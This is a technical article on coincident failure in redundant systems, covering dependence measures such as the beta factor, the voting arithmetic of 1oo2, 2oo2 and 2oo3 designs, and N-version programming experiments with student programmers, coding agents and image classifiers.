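# Defining coincident failure for redundant classifiers and learned controllers

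## Redundant channels and the figures used for their dependence

Coincident failure is the failure of two or more redundant parts of a system on the same occasion. A backup is little use if it fails when the main part does. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry has published guidance on the problem since 1975, and other industries have followed. Most of that work concerns hardware such as valves and pressure sensors. Engineers now also run trained models side by side, such as two image classifiers watching the same stretch of railway track. It is much less obvious what "failing together" means for models.

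### Channels, demands and adjudicators

In a redundant system, a channel is one complete path from input to output, here usually a trained model with its sensor. A demand is one occasion when the system must respond correctly.

Traditionally, a second channel is there to take over when hardware breaks. With software, a second channel is also useful because testing one version supports only modest claims about its reliability. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), testers must see a program handle about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. For one in 10,000, they need about 46,000. If two channels each failed once in 1,000 demands, and did so independently, they would fail together only once in a million, and supporting that claim would not require millions of tests.

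An identical copy of a program contains the same design faults and fails on the same demands, so engineers build the channels differently and hope that they fail differently. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that this diversity improves reliability somewhat, but that the assumption that the channels fail independently has proved untenable. Someone therefore has to assess how much dependence remains.

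Take a driverless train with two obstacle classifiers, A and B. Each looks at the track ahead and reports "obstacle" or "clear". A miss is a report of "clear" when there is an obstacle, and a false alarm is a report of "obstacle" when there is none. The adjudicator is the part that turns the two reports into one command to the brakes. It can be a voter, a comparator or a plain OR gate. Three arrangements come up again and again:

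- **1oo2 (one-out-of-two):** the train brakes if either A or B reports an obstacle.
- **2oo2 (two-out-of-two):** the train brakes only if both do.
- **2oo3 (majority of three):** there is a third classifier, C, and the adjudicator uses the output that at least two of the three share.

A 1oo2 train runs into the obstacle only if both classifiers miss it, while a single miss is enough to defeat 2oo2.

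These names are not fully standard. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a design for low-speed freight trains in which one channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network. The train treats the track as blocked if either channel reports an obstacle. The paper calls this 2oo2 because the adjudicator accepts a result only when both channels agree, and otherwise defaults to the safe side. In the terms above it is 1oo2, so an assessor who relies on the label alone will wrongly conclude that both channels must report an obstacle before the train treats the track as blocked.

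### Three figures for dependence

Two failure events are independent when the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

If failures of A and B are independent, learning that B failed on a demand does not change the probability that A failed on it too. If the probability that both fail is larger than the product of their individual failure probabilities, the dependence is positive and redundancy reduces risk by less than the product suggests. If it is smaller, the dependence is negative and redundancy helps more than it would under independence.

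Three figures describe how far a pair of channels departs from this:

- beta factor = P(A and B fail) / P(A fails)
- dependence ratio = P(A and B fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails))
- phi = (P(A and B fail) − P(A fails) × P(B fails)) / √(P(A fails) × P(A passes) × P(B fails) × P(B passes))

The beta factor, in this form, is the share of A's failures that B also has. The dependence ratio is the number of joint failures divided by the number expected if the channels failed independently, so it is 1 for independent channels. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two columns of ones and zeros, where a one marks a failure. It is 0 under independence.

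Suppose engineers run both classifiers on 10,000 demands, each with an obstacle on the track. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes.

| | Equal channels | Unequal channels |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by A | 200 | 200 |
| Misses by B | 200 | 50 |
| Both miss | 40 | 40 |
| Both miss, if independent | 4 | 1 |
| Beta factor | 0.20 | 0.20 from A's misses, 0.80 from B's |
| Dependence ratio | 10 | 40 |
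| Phi | 0.18 | 0.39 |

With equal channels, the 1oo2 train misses ten times as many obstacles as independence predicts, even though a phi of 0.18 would be considered a weak correlation in most fields. With unequal channels, the beta factor has two possible values, depending on which channel's misses are the denominator, and the dependence ratio quadruples. The train still misses 40 obstacles in 10,000. A safety claim for a 1oo2 system requires the joint miss rate, which a dependence figure does not determine without the separate failure rates.

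Dependence can also arise when neither channel influences the other. If 90% of demands occur in daylight, where each classifier misses 1% of obstacles, and 10% occur at dusk, where each misses 11%, then each misses 2% overall. If the misses are independent within daylight and within dusk, the joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.11² = 0.0013. The product of the overall rates is only 0.0004, so the dependence ratio is 3.25, because dusk is hard for both classifiers. The ratio therefore depends on the mix of demands as well as on the pair of channels, and a test set with more dusk in it would give a different value.

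Errors in this figure can change the conclusion of a safety case. Gleirscher and colleagues take a 4% miss probability for each channel and multiply, which gives 0.0016 for a module of two. They then combine three such modules, also treated as independent, and assume two obstacles or degraded inputs per day. The resulting hazard rate is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, far below their tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷. With a dependence ratio of 10 inside each module, as in the first column of the table, the module figure becomes 0.016 and the hazard rate 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. This exceeds the tolerable rate by a factor of three, even with the three modules still assumed independent of one another.

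They plan to test for independence rather than simply assume it. For each image, they would extract the pixels on which each channel's decision rested, then run a chi-squared test for dependence between the two sets. This would give only indirect evidence about misses, because the inference works only if whatever makes a channel miss an obstacle shows up in those pixels. The test may also fail to detect dependence because there is too little data. Counting joint misses on the same images would test the product rule directly.

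### Common causes and coincidences

A coincident failure is an observation that both channels failed on the same demand. Calling it a common-cause failure adds a claim about why they failed. Chance alone would produce about four of the 40 joint misses in the first column of the table, and nobody can tell from the pass/fail records which four. An investigator has to find the cause before calling any of the others a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen divide the cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several items to that root cause. For the train, the root cause might be fog, and the coupling factor would be both channels' reliance on cameras.

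Engineers have never agreed on a definition. A technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, *On the definition of common-cause failures*, remarks that the term "means different things to different people". Rausand and Lundteigen collect several versions:

- The nuclear definition (NEA, 2004) covers two or more component fault states that exist "simultaneously or within a short time interval" and result directly from a shared cause.
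- The space definition, from NASA's 2002 guide to probabilistic risk assessment, covers the failure or unavailability of more than one component "due to a shared cause during the system mission".
- IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, speaks in its 2010 edition of events "causing concurrent failures of two or more separate channels", and adds "leading to system failure".

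Those last four words change which events count. Suppose the train had a third channel with a radar, and any one of the three could trigger the brakes. If fog blinded both cameras, the radar would still detect the obstacle and the train would stop. This would be a common-cause failure of two channels under the nuclear and space definitions, but not under the IEC wording, because the system as a whole still worked. The definition used by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, is the broadest, and includes components with deficiencies that would have made them fail if a demand had arrived. A log kept for one of these purposes can therefore be useless for another.

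The 2010 wording is still current as of early December 2026. It comes from the second edition of Part 4, which contains the definitions and was published on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010). A third edition is close. Voting on Part 2 ended on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists new requirements on common-cause failures in its Annex E. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Anyone who quotes the definition in a safety case should name the edition.

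### A hardware figure applied to test errors

The beta factor dates from 1975, when K. N. Fleming proposed it for hardware. It starts from a component's failure rate λ, the number of failures per hour of operation, and splits this into an independent part and a part due to common causes. Beta is the common-cause part divided by the whole. For a 1oo2 pair that maintenance staff test at intervals of length τ, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of failure on demand as roughly

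((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

With λτ = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the first term is about 0.0001 and the second 0.001. Common-cause failures therefore account for about 90% of the pair's unreliability, even though they make up only 10% of each channel's failures. This is why assessors argue so much about β.

Assessors rarely measure the β-factor. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes a checklist in which the assessor answers 37 questions, on topics such as physical separation, staff training and environmental testing, and adds up the scores. The resulting β-factor lies between 1% and 10% for sensors. *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) finds that the checklist reflects the technology of its time and often gives estimates on the cautious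 side. That finding gives no reason to expect cautious estimates for two neural networks with overlapping training data.

A beta calculated from a model's test errors is only loosely analogous to this quantity, for several reasons. A failed valve stays failed until someone repairs it, whereas a classifier can miss one obstacle and detect the next. The hardware model also assumes that a common cause disables every channel, so its second term is the same for 1oo2 as for 2oo3. Two classifiers can be wrong on the same image but give different wrong answers, which for some adjudicators is much less serious than giving the same wrong answer.

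The hardware beta and the beta a tester counts also differ numerically. For independent channels, the hardware beta is zero, but the counted beta equals the other channel's failure rate, because that is how often the other channel fails by chance. This hardly matters at a 2% miss rate, but it does when failures are frequent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested three language models that extract official hazard codes for chemicals from web pages. On the harder inputs, the weakest model failed in 30 of 70 runs, so even with no common cause, any independent partner would show a counted beta of about 0.43 against it.

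Tunctürk and colleagues avoid that problem by keeping the original meaning. They treat the fraction of the strongest model's failure probability due to a shared cause as unknown and try five values from 0 to 1. With a perfect adjudicator, the upper estimate of the system's failure probability rises only from 0.061 to 0.071. This small rise offers limited reassurance because the strongest model never failed in the test, which left little failure probability for the fraction to apply to. Their formula also has no term for extra dependence between the two weaker models, the pair most likely to make the vote fail.

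Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a route to fail-safe design only against random hardware faults. For road vehicles, the *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) holds that using sensors that work on different principles can often reduce the common factors behind poor performance but cannot remove them.

### What a definition has to settle

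Putting numbers into the formulas above requires a definition of coincident failure that specifies what one demand is, when one channel is wrong, and which joint errors count. The hazard-code experiment shows how much each of these choices matters.

Tunctürk and colleagues submitted each substance ten times to each model. Among the seven substances with several hazard codes, one model failed in 7 of 69 runs and another in 30 of 70. If the failures were independent, both models would be expected to fail in about three runs, but there were no such runs. With a run as the demand, the dependence ratio is therefore zero, and the two models appear to complement each other. But all seven of the first model's failures came from one substance, and all 30 of the second's came from three others. With a substance as the demand, the probability of finding no overlap by chance is 4/7, so the zero is hardly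 evidence that the models complement each other.

They count a channel's answer as correct only if its set of codes exactly matches the official record, so one missing code makes the answer a failure, however minor the hazard. In each of its 30 failures, the weakest model left out a single code, so a rule that allowed one missing code would remove them all. That rule would still count the other model's seven failures, because it returned no codes at all in those runs.

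The adjudicator in that system votes code by code. If two models each omit a different code, both are wrong, but each code still has two votes and the output is correct. If both omit the same code, the output loses it. For simplicity, the calculation treats any two failed models as a system failure, which Tunctürk and colleagues describe as a conservative approximation. The train's classifiers have only two possible reports, so two misses are always the same wrong answer. Even there, a pair of misses affects a 1oo2 system very differently from a pair of false alarms.

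## Which joint errors defeat each architecture

Whether a pair of errors does harm depends on the adjudicator, so a useful definition starts from the adjudicator's rule and identifies the combinations of channel errors that produce a bad output.

### Braking on one report or on two

A 1oo2 train fails to brake for an obstacle only if both classifiers miss it, and it brakes on a clear track if either one raises a false alarm:

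- P(no braking, given an obstacle) = P(A and B miss)
- P(false braking, given a clear track) = P(A false alarm) + P(B false alarm) − P(both)

A 2oo2 train needs both reports before it brakes, so the two formulas change places:

- P(no braking, given an obstacle) = P(A misses) + P(B misses) − P(A and B miss)
- P(false braking, given a clear track) = P(A and B both raise a false alarm)

In the earlier example, each channel misses 200 obstacles in 10,000, and 40 of those misses are shared. The 2oo2 train therefore misses 360 obstacles, against 396 under independence. The same dependence that multiplies the 1oo2 train's misses by ten cuts the 2oo2 train's misses by about 9%, because the more misses the channels share, the fewer obstacles are missed by at least one of them. For false alarms, dependence helps 1oo2 and hurts 2oo2. If each classifier raises 300 false alarms in 10,000 clear demands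 and they share 100, the 1oo2 train brakes unnecessarily 500 times, against 591 under independence, and the 2oo2 train does so 100 times, against 9.

Both classifiers are wrong on 140 of the 20,000 demands, but this total is no use for either train. For 1oo2, 40 of the 140 are the dangerous events, while the other 100 reduce the number of stops, because two false alarms on the same demand cause one stop instead of two.

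A count of zero simultaneous errors can also be misleading. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment with programs for a nuclear reactor protection system, in which researchers measured the dependence ratio for pairs of faults. Some pairs had strongly negative dependence. When wrong, one program always gave a 1 and the other always gave a 0. A wrong 1 requires that the right answer be 0, so the two could never be wrong together. Suppose, similarly, that classifier A's only errors are false alarms and classifier B's only errors are misses. They have no simultaneous errors. A 1oo2 train with this pair never misses an obstacle, but a 2oo2 train misses every obstacle that B misses.

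The CANDU nuclear reactor's shutdown system is a fairly pure case of 1oo2. According to Bishop, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, with no voting between them. An assessor of such a system mainly needs the rate at which both computer systems fail to trip on the same demand.

### Comparing two labels

Now let the classifiers name what they see: person, vehicle, animal or clear track. A comparator passes the label on if the two agree and stops the train if they differ. It passes on a wrong label only if both classifiers give the same wrong one. Assuming that each demand has exactly one right label,

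- P(wrong label passed on) = P(A and B give the same wrong label)
- P(stop) = P(A wrong) + P(B wrong) − P(both wrong) − P(same wrong label)

The second formula adds the probabilities of the two ways the classifiers can disagree. Either exactly one is wrong, which has probability P(A wrong) + P(B wrong) − 2 × P(both wrong), or both are wrong with different labels, which has probability P(both wrong) − P(same wrong label).

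If each classifier is wrong on 2% of demands, both are wrong on 0.6%, and both give the same wrong label on 0.2%, then the comparator forwards a wrong label on 0.2% of demands and stops the train on 3.2%. Neither rate equals the 0.6% rate of simultaneous errors. A single classifier would have forwarded ten times as many wrong labels without ever stopping the train.

The assumption that each input has one right label can fail. Bishop gives the example of a railway interlocking that must hold one of two trains and let the other pass. Either choice is acceptable, so two faultless programs can disagree, and a comparator would then stop both trains even though neither program had made an error.

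Stops are also easier to observe than shared errors. The system can log every stop without knowing the right label, but when both classifiers give the same wrong label, the log looks the same as it would for a correct answer. Testing can have the same problem. Engineers have proposed running two programs on huge numbers of test cases and treating agreement as correctness, which saves working out the right answers. Two early experiments with double programming did this, so they could have missed the errors that a comparator lets through.

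### Majority of three

With three channels and a majority vote, trouble starts when at least two are wrong. Adding up the three pair probabilities counts a demand with exactly two wrong channels once, which is right, but counts a demand with three wrong channels three times. Subtracting the triple probability twice corrects this:

P(at least two wrong) = P(A and B wrong) + P(A and C wrong) + P(B and C wrong) − 2 × P(all three wrong)

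The formula for identical wrong outputs has the same shape. Write S(AB) for the probability that A and B give the same wrong label, and S(ABC) for the probability that all three do:

P(at least two give the same wrong label) = S(AB) + S(AC) + S(BC) − 2 × S(ABC)

This works because if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, so a demand can have zero, one or three matching wrong pairs, but not two. This rule does not hold when an adjudicator compares numbers within a tolerance, which is one reason voting on continuous commands needs separate treatment.

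The probability that all three channels are wrong together matters a great deal. Suppose again that each channel is wrong on 2% of demands and that each pair is jointly wrong on 0.6%, which is 60 demands in 10,000. If the same 60 demands defeat all three channels, at least two are wrong on 0.6% of demands. If the three pairs fail on three separate sets of 60, the figure is 1.8%, barely better than the 2% for a single channel. Every pairwise statistic is the same in both cases, including the beta factor (0.3), the dependence ratio (15) and phi.

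The majority vote does best when all three channels fail together, because two errors already defeat it and a third on the same demand does no further damage. The order reverses for a train that brakes on any one of three reports. It would miss 60 obstacles in the first case and none in the second.

Pair data do not determine a three-channel figure without a further assumption. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, raise this objection to an earlier model that used pairwise probabilities to calculate how likely larger groups were to give the same wrong output. In their view, this reintroduces a form of independence at a higher level. They also doubt that a single correlation coefficient can describe channels whose chance of failing together varies from input to input.

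Even specialists can get the step from pairs to triples wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) describes an experiment in which 34 student teams wrote the same program for an aircraft's motion sensors. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs, called versions, to one specification, and a voter combines the results. In 100,000 tests, one pair of versions failed together 25 times and another pair 32 times, and no three versions failed together. The average over all 561 pairs is therefore 57/561, or 0.10 joint failures. For systems of three, the paper mistakenly divides the same 57 by the number of possible triples, 5,984, to get 0.0095, and concludes that three versions are 11 times as reliable as two.

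But each pair belongs to 32 different triples, and all 32 lose the vote when that pair fails. The average for a majority of three is 57 × 32 / 5,984, or 0.30, which is three times the pair figure. The formula above gives the same factor of three when the triple probability is zero. The paper's improvement over a single version falls from about 15,000 times to about 460 times.

The results in the table hold if the adjudicator has no faults and each of the two label systems has a safe state to enter when its labels differ.

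| Architecture | Harmful event | Costly event | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 braking | Both miss | At least one false alarm | Joint miss rate; each false-alarm rate and the joint rate |
| 2oo2 braking | At least one miss | Both raise a false alarm | Each miss rate and the joint rate; joint false-alarm rate |
| 2oo3 braking | At least two miss | At least two false alarms | Three pair rates and the triple rate, for misses and for false alarms |
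| Label comparator | Both give the same wrong label | The labels differ | Rate of identical wrong labels; each error rate; rate of simultaneous errors |
| 2oo3 label vote | At least two give the same wrong label | No two labels agree | Pair and triple rates of identical wrong labels; pair and triple rates of simultaneous errors |

How to weigh a miss against a false alarm is a separate question, and so is whether every wrong label is harmful.

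### A vote with no winner

When three channels give three different labels, the vote has no winner. Arlat, Kanoun and Laprie (1990), in *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems*, built a model around this case. They call a failure benign if the adjudicator finds no acceptable result and delivers nothing, and catastrophic if it delivers a wrong result. They separate the two because a system must detect that it has no proper answer before it can start any safety procedure. Reliability then concerns the time to the first failure of either kind, and safety concerns the time to the first catastrophic failure.

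The model sorts faults into two classes. Related faults come from a shared specification or from links between the separate developments, and they produce similar errors. Independent faults produce distinct errors. On each run, let q1 be the probability that an independent fault shows up in a given version, q2 the probability that a related fault shows up in two particular versions, and q3 the probability that one shows up in all three. With a faultless adjudicator, their approximate formulas reduce to

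- P(failure of either kind) = 3 × q2 + q3 + 3 × q1²
- P(catastrophic failure) = 3 × q2 + q3

The term 3 × q1² covers independent faults that occur in two versions on the same run, for any of the three pairs. The two wrong versions disagree with each other and with the correct one, so the adjudicator receives three different results and delivers none. This is a reliability failure but not a safety failure. The other two terms restate the formula for identical wrong outputs in different notation, since each pair gives the same wrong answer with probability q2 + q3.

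If q1 = 2% and q2 = q3 = 0.01%, the system fails on 0.16% of runs. Three quarters of these failures are votes without a winner. The rest, 0.04% of all runs, are catastrophic.

This analysis assumes that independent faults give distinct errors. Arlat and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that independent faults can produce similar errors, but call such cases very rare. That was reasonable for programs that calculate long numbers, but it cannot hold for a classifier with two possible reports, because any two wrong reports on the same input are identical. The whole term 3 × q1² then belongs in the safety formula, and the catastrophic rate in the example rises from 0.04% to 0.16%. For the same reason, Kim, Vouk and McAllister call binary outputs "a real safety problem for voting algorithms" in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*.

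The effect is smaller with more labels. If there are r labels and a channel that errs is equally likely to pick any of the r − 1 wrong ones, two independent errors match with probability 1/(r − 1). With ten labels, a ninth of the 3 × q1² term becomes catastrophic, which adds about 0.013 percentage points in the example. Trained classifiers don't spread their errors evenly, though, so how often they give the same wrong label should be measured.

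Arlat and colleagues also conclude from the model that two versions are better than three if safety matters more than reliability, because a triple contains three pairs that can agree on a wrong answer. In the example, a compared pair delivers a wrong result on 0.02% of runs, half the rate of the triple. But a single error in either version now stops the system, which happens on about 4% of runs instead of 0.12%. They also find that when a voting system discards a version that the other two have outvoted, safety always improves, but reliability improves only in some cases.

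Bishop reaches the same ranking with a cruder calculation. Let p be the probability that a version contains no faults, and assume pessimistically that all faulty versions make the same errors. A compared pair is unsafe only if both versions are faulty, which has probability (1 − p)². A triple is unsafe if at least two are faulty, which has probability (1 − p)² × (1 + 2p). At p = 0.9, these probabilities are 1% for the pair and 2.8% for the triple.

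The joint event also depends on the voting rule. Kim and colleagues compare majority voting with consensus voting, which returns the most frequent answer even if fewer than half the versions gave it. Suppose two of five versions are right and the other three give three different wrong answers. No answer has a majority, but consensus voting returns the right one. In one of their groups of seven versions, majority voting was right on 468 of 500 inputs and consensus voting on 493. Defining the joint event as "at least four of seven wrong" would be correct for majority voting but would greatly overstate the failures of consensus voting.

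### The dispute over the 1986 experiment

The best-known measurement of coincident failure led to a long argument about what to count. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that they would not filter out shared faults. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs.

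For each input, a program produced 241 bits, of which only the launch decision was a true output and the other 240 were intermediate results. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any bit differed from the corresponding bit of a thoroughly tested reference program, or if the program crashed.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number of inputs on which at least two would be expected to fail if failures were independent. The test statistic was 100.5, well above the 2.33 threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% level.

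The introduction of the 1986 paper describes common-mode failures as identical incorrect outputs on the same input, but the experiment counted any two failures on the same input, identical or not. Mark Joseph, who wrote a dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1988, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result "only if similar, coincident errors are generated", and that counting every case in which a majority fails is therefore incorrect.

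Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a program also fails when it gives no output but should have. They cited the standard definition of failure at the time, the inability to perform a required function within specified limits. They added that if giving no output were acceptable, a programmer could make any program as reliable as desired by having it abort on every run.

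In the model of Arlat and colleagues, Joseph's rule counts only catastrophic failures, while Knight and Leveson's also counts benign ones. A program that always aborts is perfectly safe in that model but completely unreliable. Each side was right about voting only for some systems, depending on whether the system has a safe state.

Some systems have a safe state to enter when their programs disagree. The 1986 paper describes a railway control system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that runs two programs and switches the signals to red if their results differ. It also describes the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, which disconnects when the results of its two programs differ by more than a threshold for a set time. Backup procedures then allow the crew to fly on and land safely. In these systems only an agreed wrong output is dangerous, so an assessor should count only those, as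 Joseph did. Eckhardt and Lee accept that a detected failure may be less serious than an undetected one, but they consider software with a critical function and explicitly assume that there is "no safe-down state". Under that assumption a vote without a winner is as bad as a wrong output, and different wrong answers count as much as identical ones.

Without a safe state, the costly events in the last two rows of the table become harmful. For the 2oo3 label vote, the two columns then add up to the probability that at least two channels are wrong, which is Knight and Leveson's event. For the label comparator, they add up to the probability that at least one channel is wrong, so in this case two channels with a comparator are worse than either channel alone.

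Bishop points out that a disagreement in the launch program would in practice delay a launch by only a few cycles, because new radar data keep arriving. A vote without a winner is a failure if the demand is a single cycle, but it may not be one if the demand is the whole approach of a missile.

Knight and Leveson also had a factual answer, which is more convincing for their own experiment. After critics complained that they had compared all 241 bits as a block, they repeated the vote bit by bit and got identical results. If two of three programs are wrong in different bits, a bit-by-bit vote corrects both errors. The vote fails only where two programs are wrong in the same bit, and they necessarily agree there because a bit has only one wrong value. The unchanged results therefore suggest that the joint failures they had counted contained matching errors. Counting only errors that match in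 at least one bit would not have improved the programs' measured reliability.

The critics had compared faults as well as failures. A team at the same university reported only one identical pair among 82 faults that it removed from six programs before acceptance, and contrasted this with the 1986 results. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, not faults. Their data show that a count of shared faults is a poor substitute for a count of joint failures. Four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This shared fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, faults in quite different parts of two programs sometimes caused failures on the same inputs.

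The structure of the problem may have raised the dependence too. The launch specification contains many OR operations, and Bishop explains that these can make failures coincide because an OR hides an error in one condition whenever another condition is true. Suppose two programs have independent internal errors at rates a and b, and these errors are visible only when the other conditions are all false, which happens with probability P0. The programs then fail at rates a × P0 and b × P0, but they fail together at rate a × b × P0, so the dependence ratio is 1/P0. If P0 is 5%, the ratio is 20, even though the internal errors are independent. Bishop thinks the launch problem could be something of a worst case for this effect. An assessor should therefore record where in the calculation the adjudicator compares the channels, because the same two programs can look independent at one point and strongly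 dependent at another.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Each of 23 language models, running in software that let it write and run code, wrote a program for the original launch specification in each of three programming languages. Of the resulting 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. As in 1986, a program failed if any of 241 bits was wrong.

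Of the 48 programs, 27 did not fail on any of a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents.

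Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote within each. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed.

The ratio of 429 to 115.36, about 3.7, describes the event "any two or more of 48 programs fail on this input". No one builds a system that this event would defeat, so 3.7 can't serve as the dependence ratio in a safety case for two channels. An input on which 18 programs fail also counts only once, the same as an input on which two fail, although it contains 153 failing pairs.

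The published mean of 130.99 and number of triples without failures both come out exactly if 18 programs share the same 419 failing inputs and one other pair shares 10. In that case, 153 of the 1,128 pairs have 419 joint failures each, one pair has 10, and the remaining 974 have none. Two programs that fail on exactly those 419 inputs have a beta factor of 1 and a dependence ratio of about 2,400. The ratio is undefined for 918 pairs, because at least one program never failed, and zero for another 56. No pair has a ratio near 3.7.

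Joint failures in the 1986 data are similarly uneven across pairs of programs. Of the 162 pairs with one program from each university, 126 never failed together. Program 20 failed on all 323 inputs where program 8 failed, though less than one joint failure would be expected by chance. Programs 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, compared with 11 expected by chance.

We can compare the two experiments by adding up the failing pairs over all inputs. The figures for pairs, and the 1986 figures for single programs and triples, are calculated from the published failure counts.

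| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs with at least two failures, observed and expected | 1,255 and 127 | 429 and 115 |
| Ratio | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| Failing pairs over all inputs, observed and expected | 4,550 and 128 | 64,117 and 116 |
| Ratio | 36 | about 550 |
| Mean failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Mean failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |

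The agents' programs look less dependent than the students' by the count of inputs, but far more dependent by the count of pairs. The count of pairs is the relevant one for a vote among three, and it is consistent with the last two rows, where voting reduced the students' failures by a factor of 19 and the agents' by a factor of three.

Even that factor of three is due in large part to one program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the mean for one program would be about 173 failures, and the mean for a triple would still be between 120 and 140. Voting is good at removing one bad channel, but it doesn't help with the 419 inputs once two members of a triple share the mistake. Ron and colleagues found that the worst triples failed on exactly 419 inputs. Their conclusion that voting helps on average is correct, but an engineer who has already tested the channels and thrown out the worst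 one should expect a much smaller gain.

The ratio also depends on which programs are pooled. The same 419 inputs have joint failures within each language, but the expected number is 23.97 for Python, 4.91 for Rust and 2.70 for Pascal, so the ratios are about 17, 85 and 155.

In Ron and colleagues' voting analysis, a triple fails on an input whenever at least two of its members fail, whether or not their wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson counted the same event, which suits a system without a safe state. For a system that can stop safely, 130.99 is an upper limit on the mean number of wrong outputs delivered. Programs with the same circle mistake probably get the same bits wrong, so the true figure is probably close to that limit. Ron and colleagues saved the mismatched outputs of each failed run, so they could count the identical ones without repeating the experiment.

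## Class labels: wrong together or wrong in the same way

When two classifiers name what they see, their joint errors split into two groups:

P(both wrong) = P(same wrong label) + P(different wrong labels)

When redundant classifiers are wrong on the same input, a label comparator lets the error through if their labels match and stops the train if they differ. An assessor therefore needs both terms, "wrong together" and "wrong in the same way". Joint errors always match when there are only two classes, but with three or more, anywhere from none to all of them may match.

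Adding channels has the opposite effect, because it makes it more likely that at least two wrong classifiers give the same label. With three classes there are only two wrong labels, so if three classifiers are all wrong, at least two must agree, and a majority vote outputs their wrong label.

### Image classifiers

Some of the best-known measurements cover only simultaneous errors. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters (26 classes) or the animals and machines in the CIFAR-10 image collection (ten classes). A network failed if its label was wrong. For two networks trained on the same images, phi was 0.71 on letters and 0.73 on CIFAR-10. Training them on separate images lowered phi to 0.58 and 0.66, while changing the architecture or starting weights made almost no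 difference.

The lower correlation did little to reduce joint errors, because the networks with separate training images were also less accurate. If the two networks in each pair were equally accurate, the published figures imply that both were wrong on about 6.5% of letters whichever way they were trained. On CIFAR-10, the joint error rate rose from 22% to 26%.

Gottschalk and colleagues' simplest redundant system works as long as at least one network is right. That suits a train that brakes on a report from either network, but not class labels, because an adjudicator that receives "cat" from one network and "dog" from the other cannot determine which is right. For labels, the analyst has to separate joint errors where the networks give the same wrong label from those where they give different wrong labels before calculating phi, because phi cannot be split afterwards.

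In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) tested a comparator on 10,000 handwritten digits. For each pair of networks, they published how often both were right, how often both gave the same wrong digit and how often the two disagreed. With each network's accuracy, these figures are enough to calculate how often both were wrong. One pair of convolutional networks were both wrong on 24 images, compared with 0.2 expected if their errors were independent, and they gave the same wrong digit on 21 of the 24.

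*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) reports both counts for CIFAR-10. It compares networks trained from different random starting weights with networks from the same basin. Two networks are in the same basin if the loss, the quantity that training minimises, barely changes along the straight line between their weights. The table shows the results for one architecture, ResNet, below three of Doran and Reif's pairs. The joint error rates and the shares are calculated from the published figures.

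| Pair | Both wrong | Same wrong label | Share of joint errors that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two fully connected networks | 1.26% | 1.12% | 89% |
| Digits, two convolutional networks | 0.24% | 0.21% | 88% |
| Digits, one of each type | 0.25% | 0.19% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, different starting weights | 18.6% | 10.5% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, same basin | 24.2% | 19.7% | 81% |

Classifiers in the same basin make 30% more simultaneous errors than classifiers with different starting weights, but they give identical wrong labels 88% more often. An engineer who counted only simultaneous errors would underestimate how many more errors a comparator would miss. Majority-vote accuracy was also lower, at 71.2% within one basin compared with 77.5% with different starting weights.

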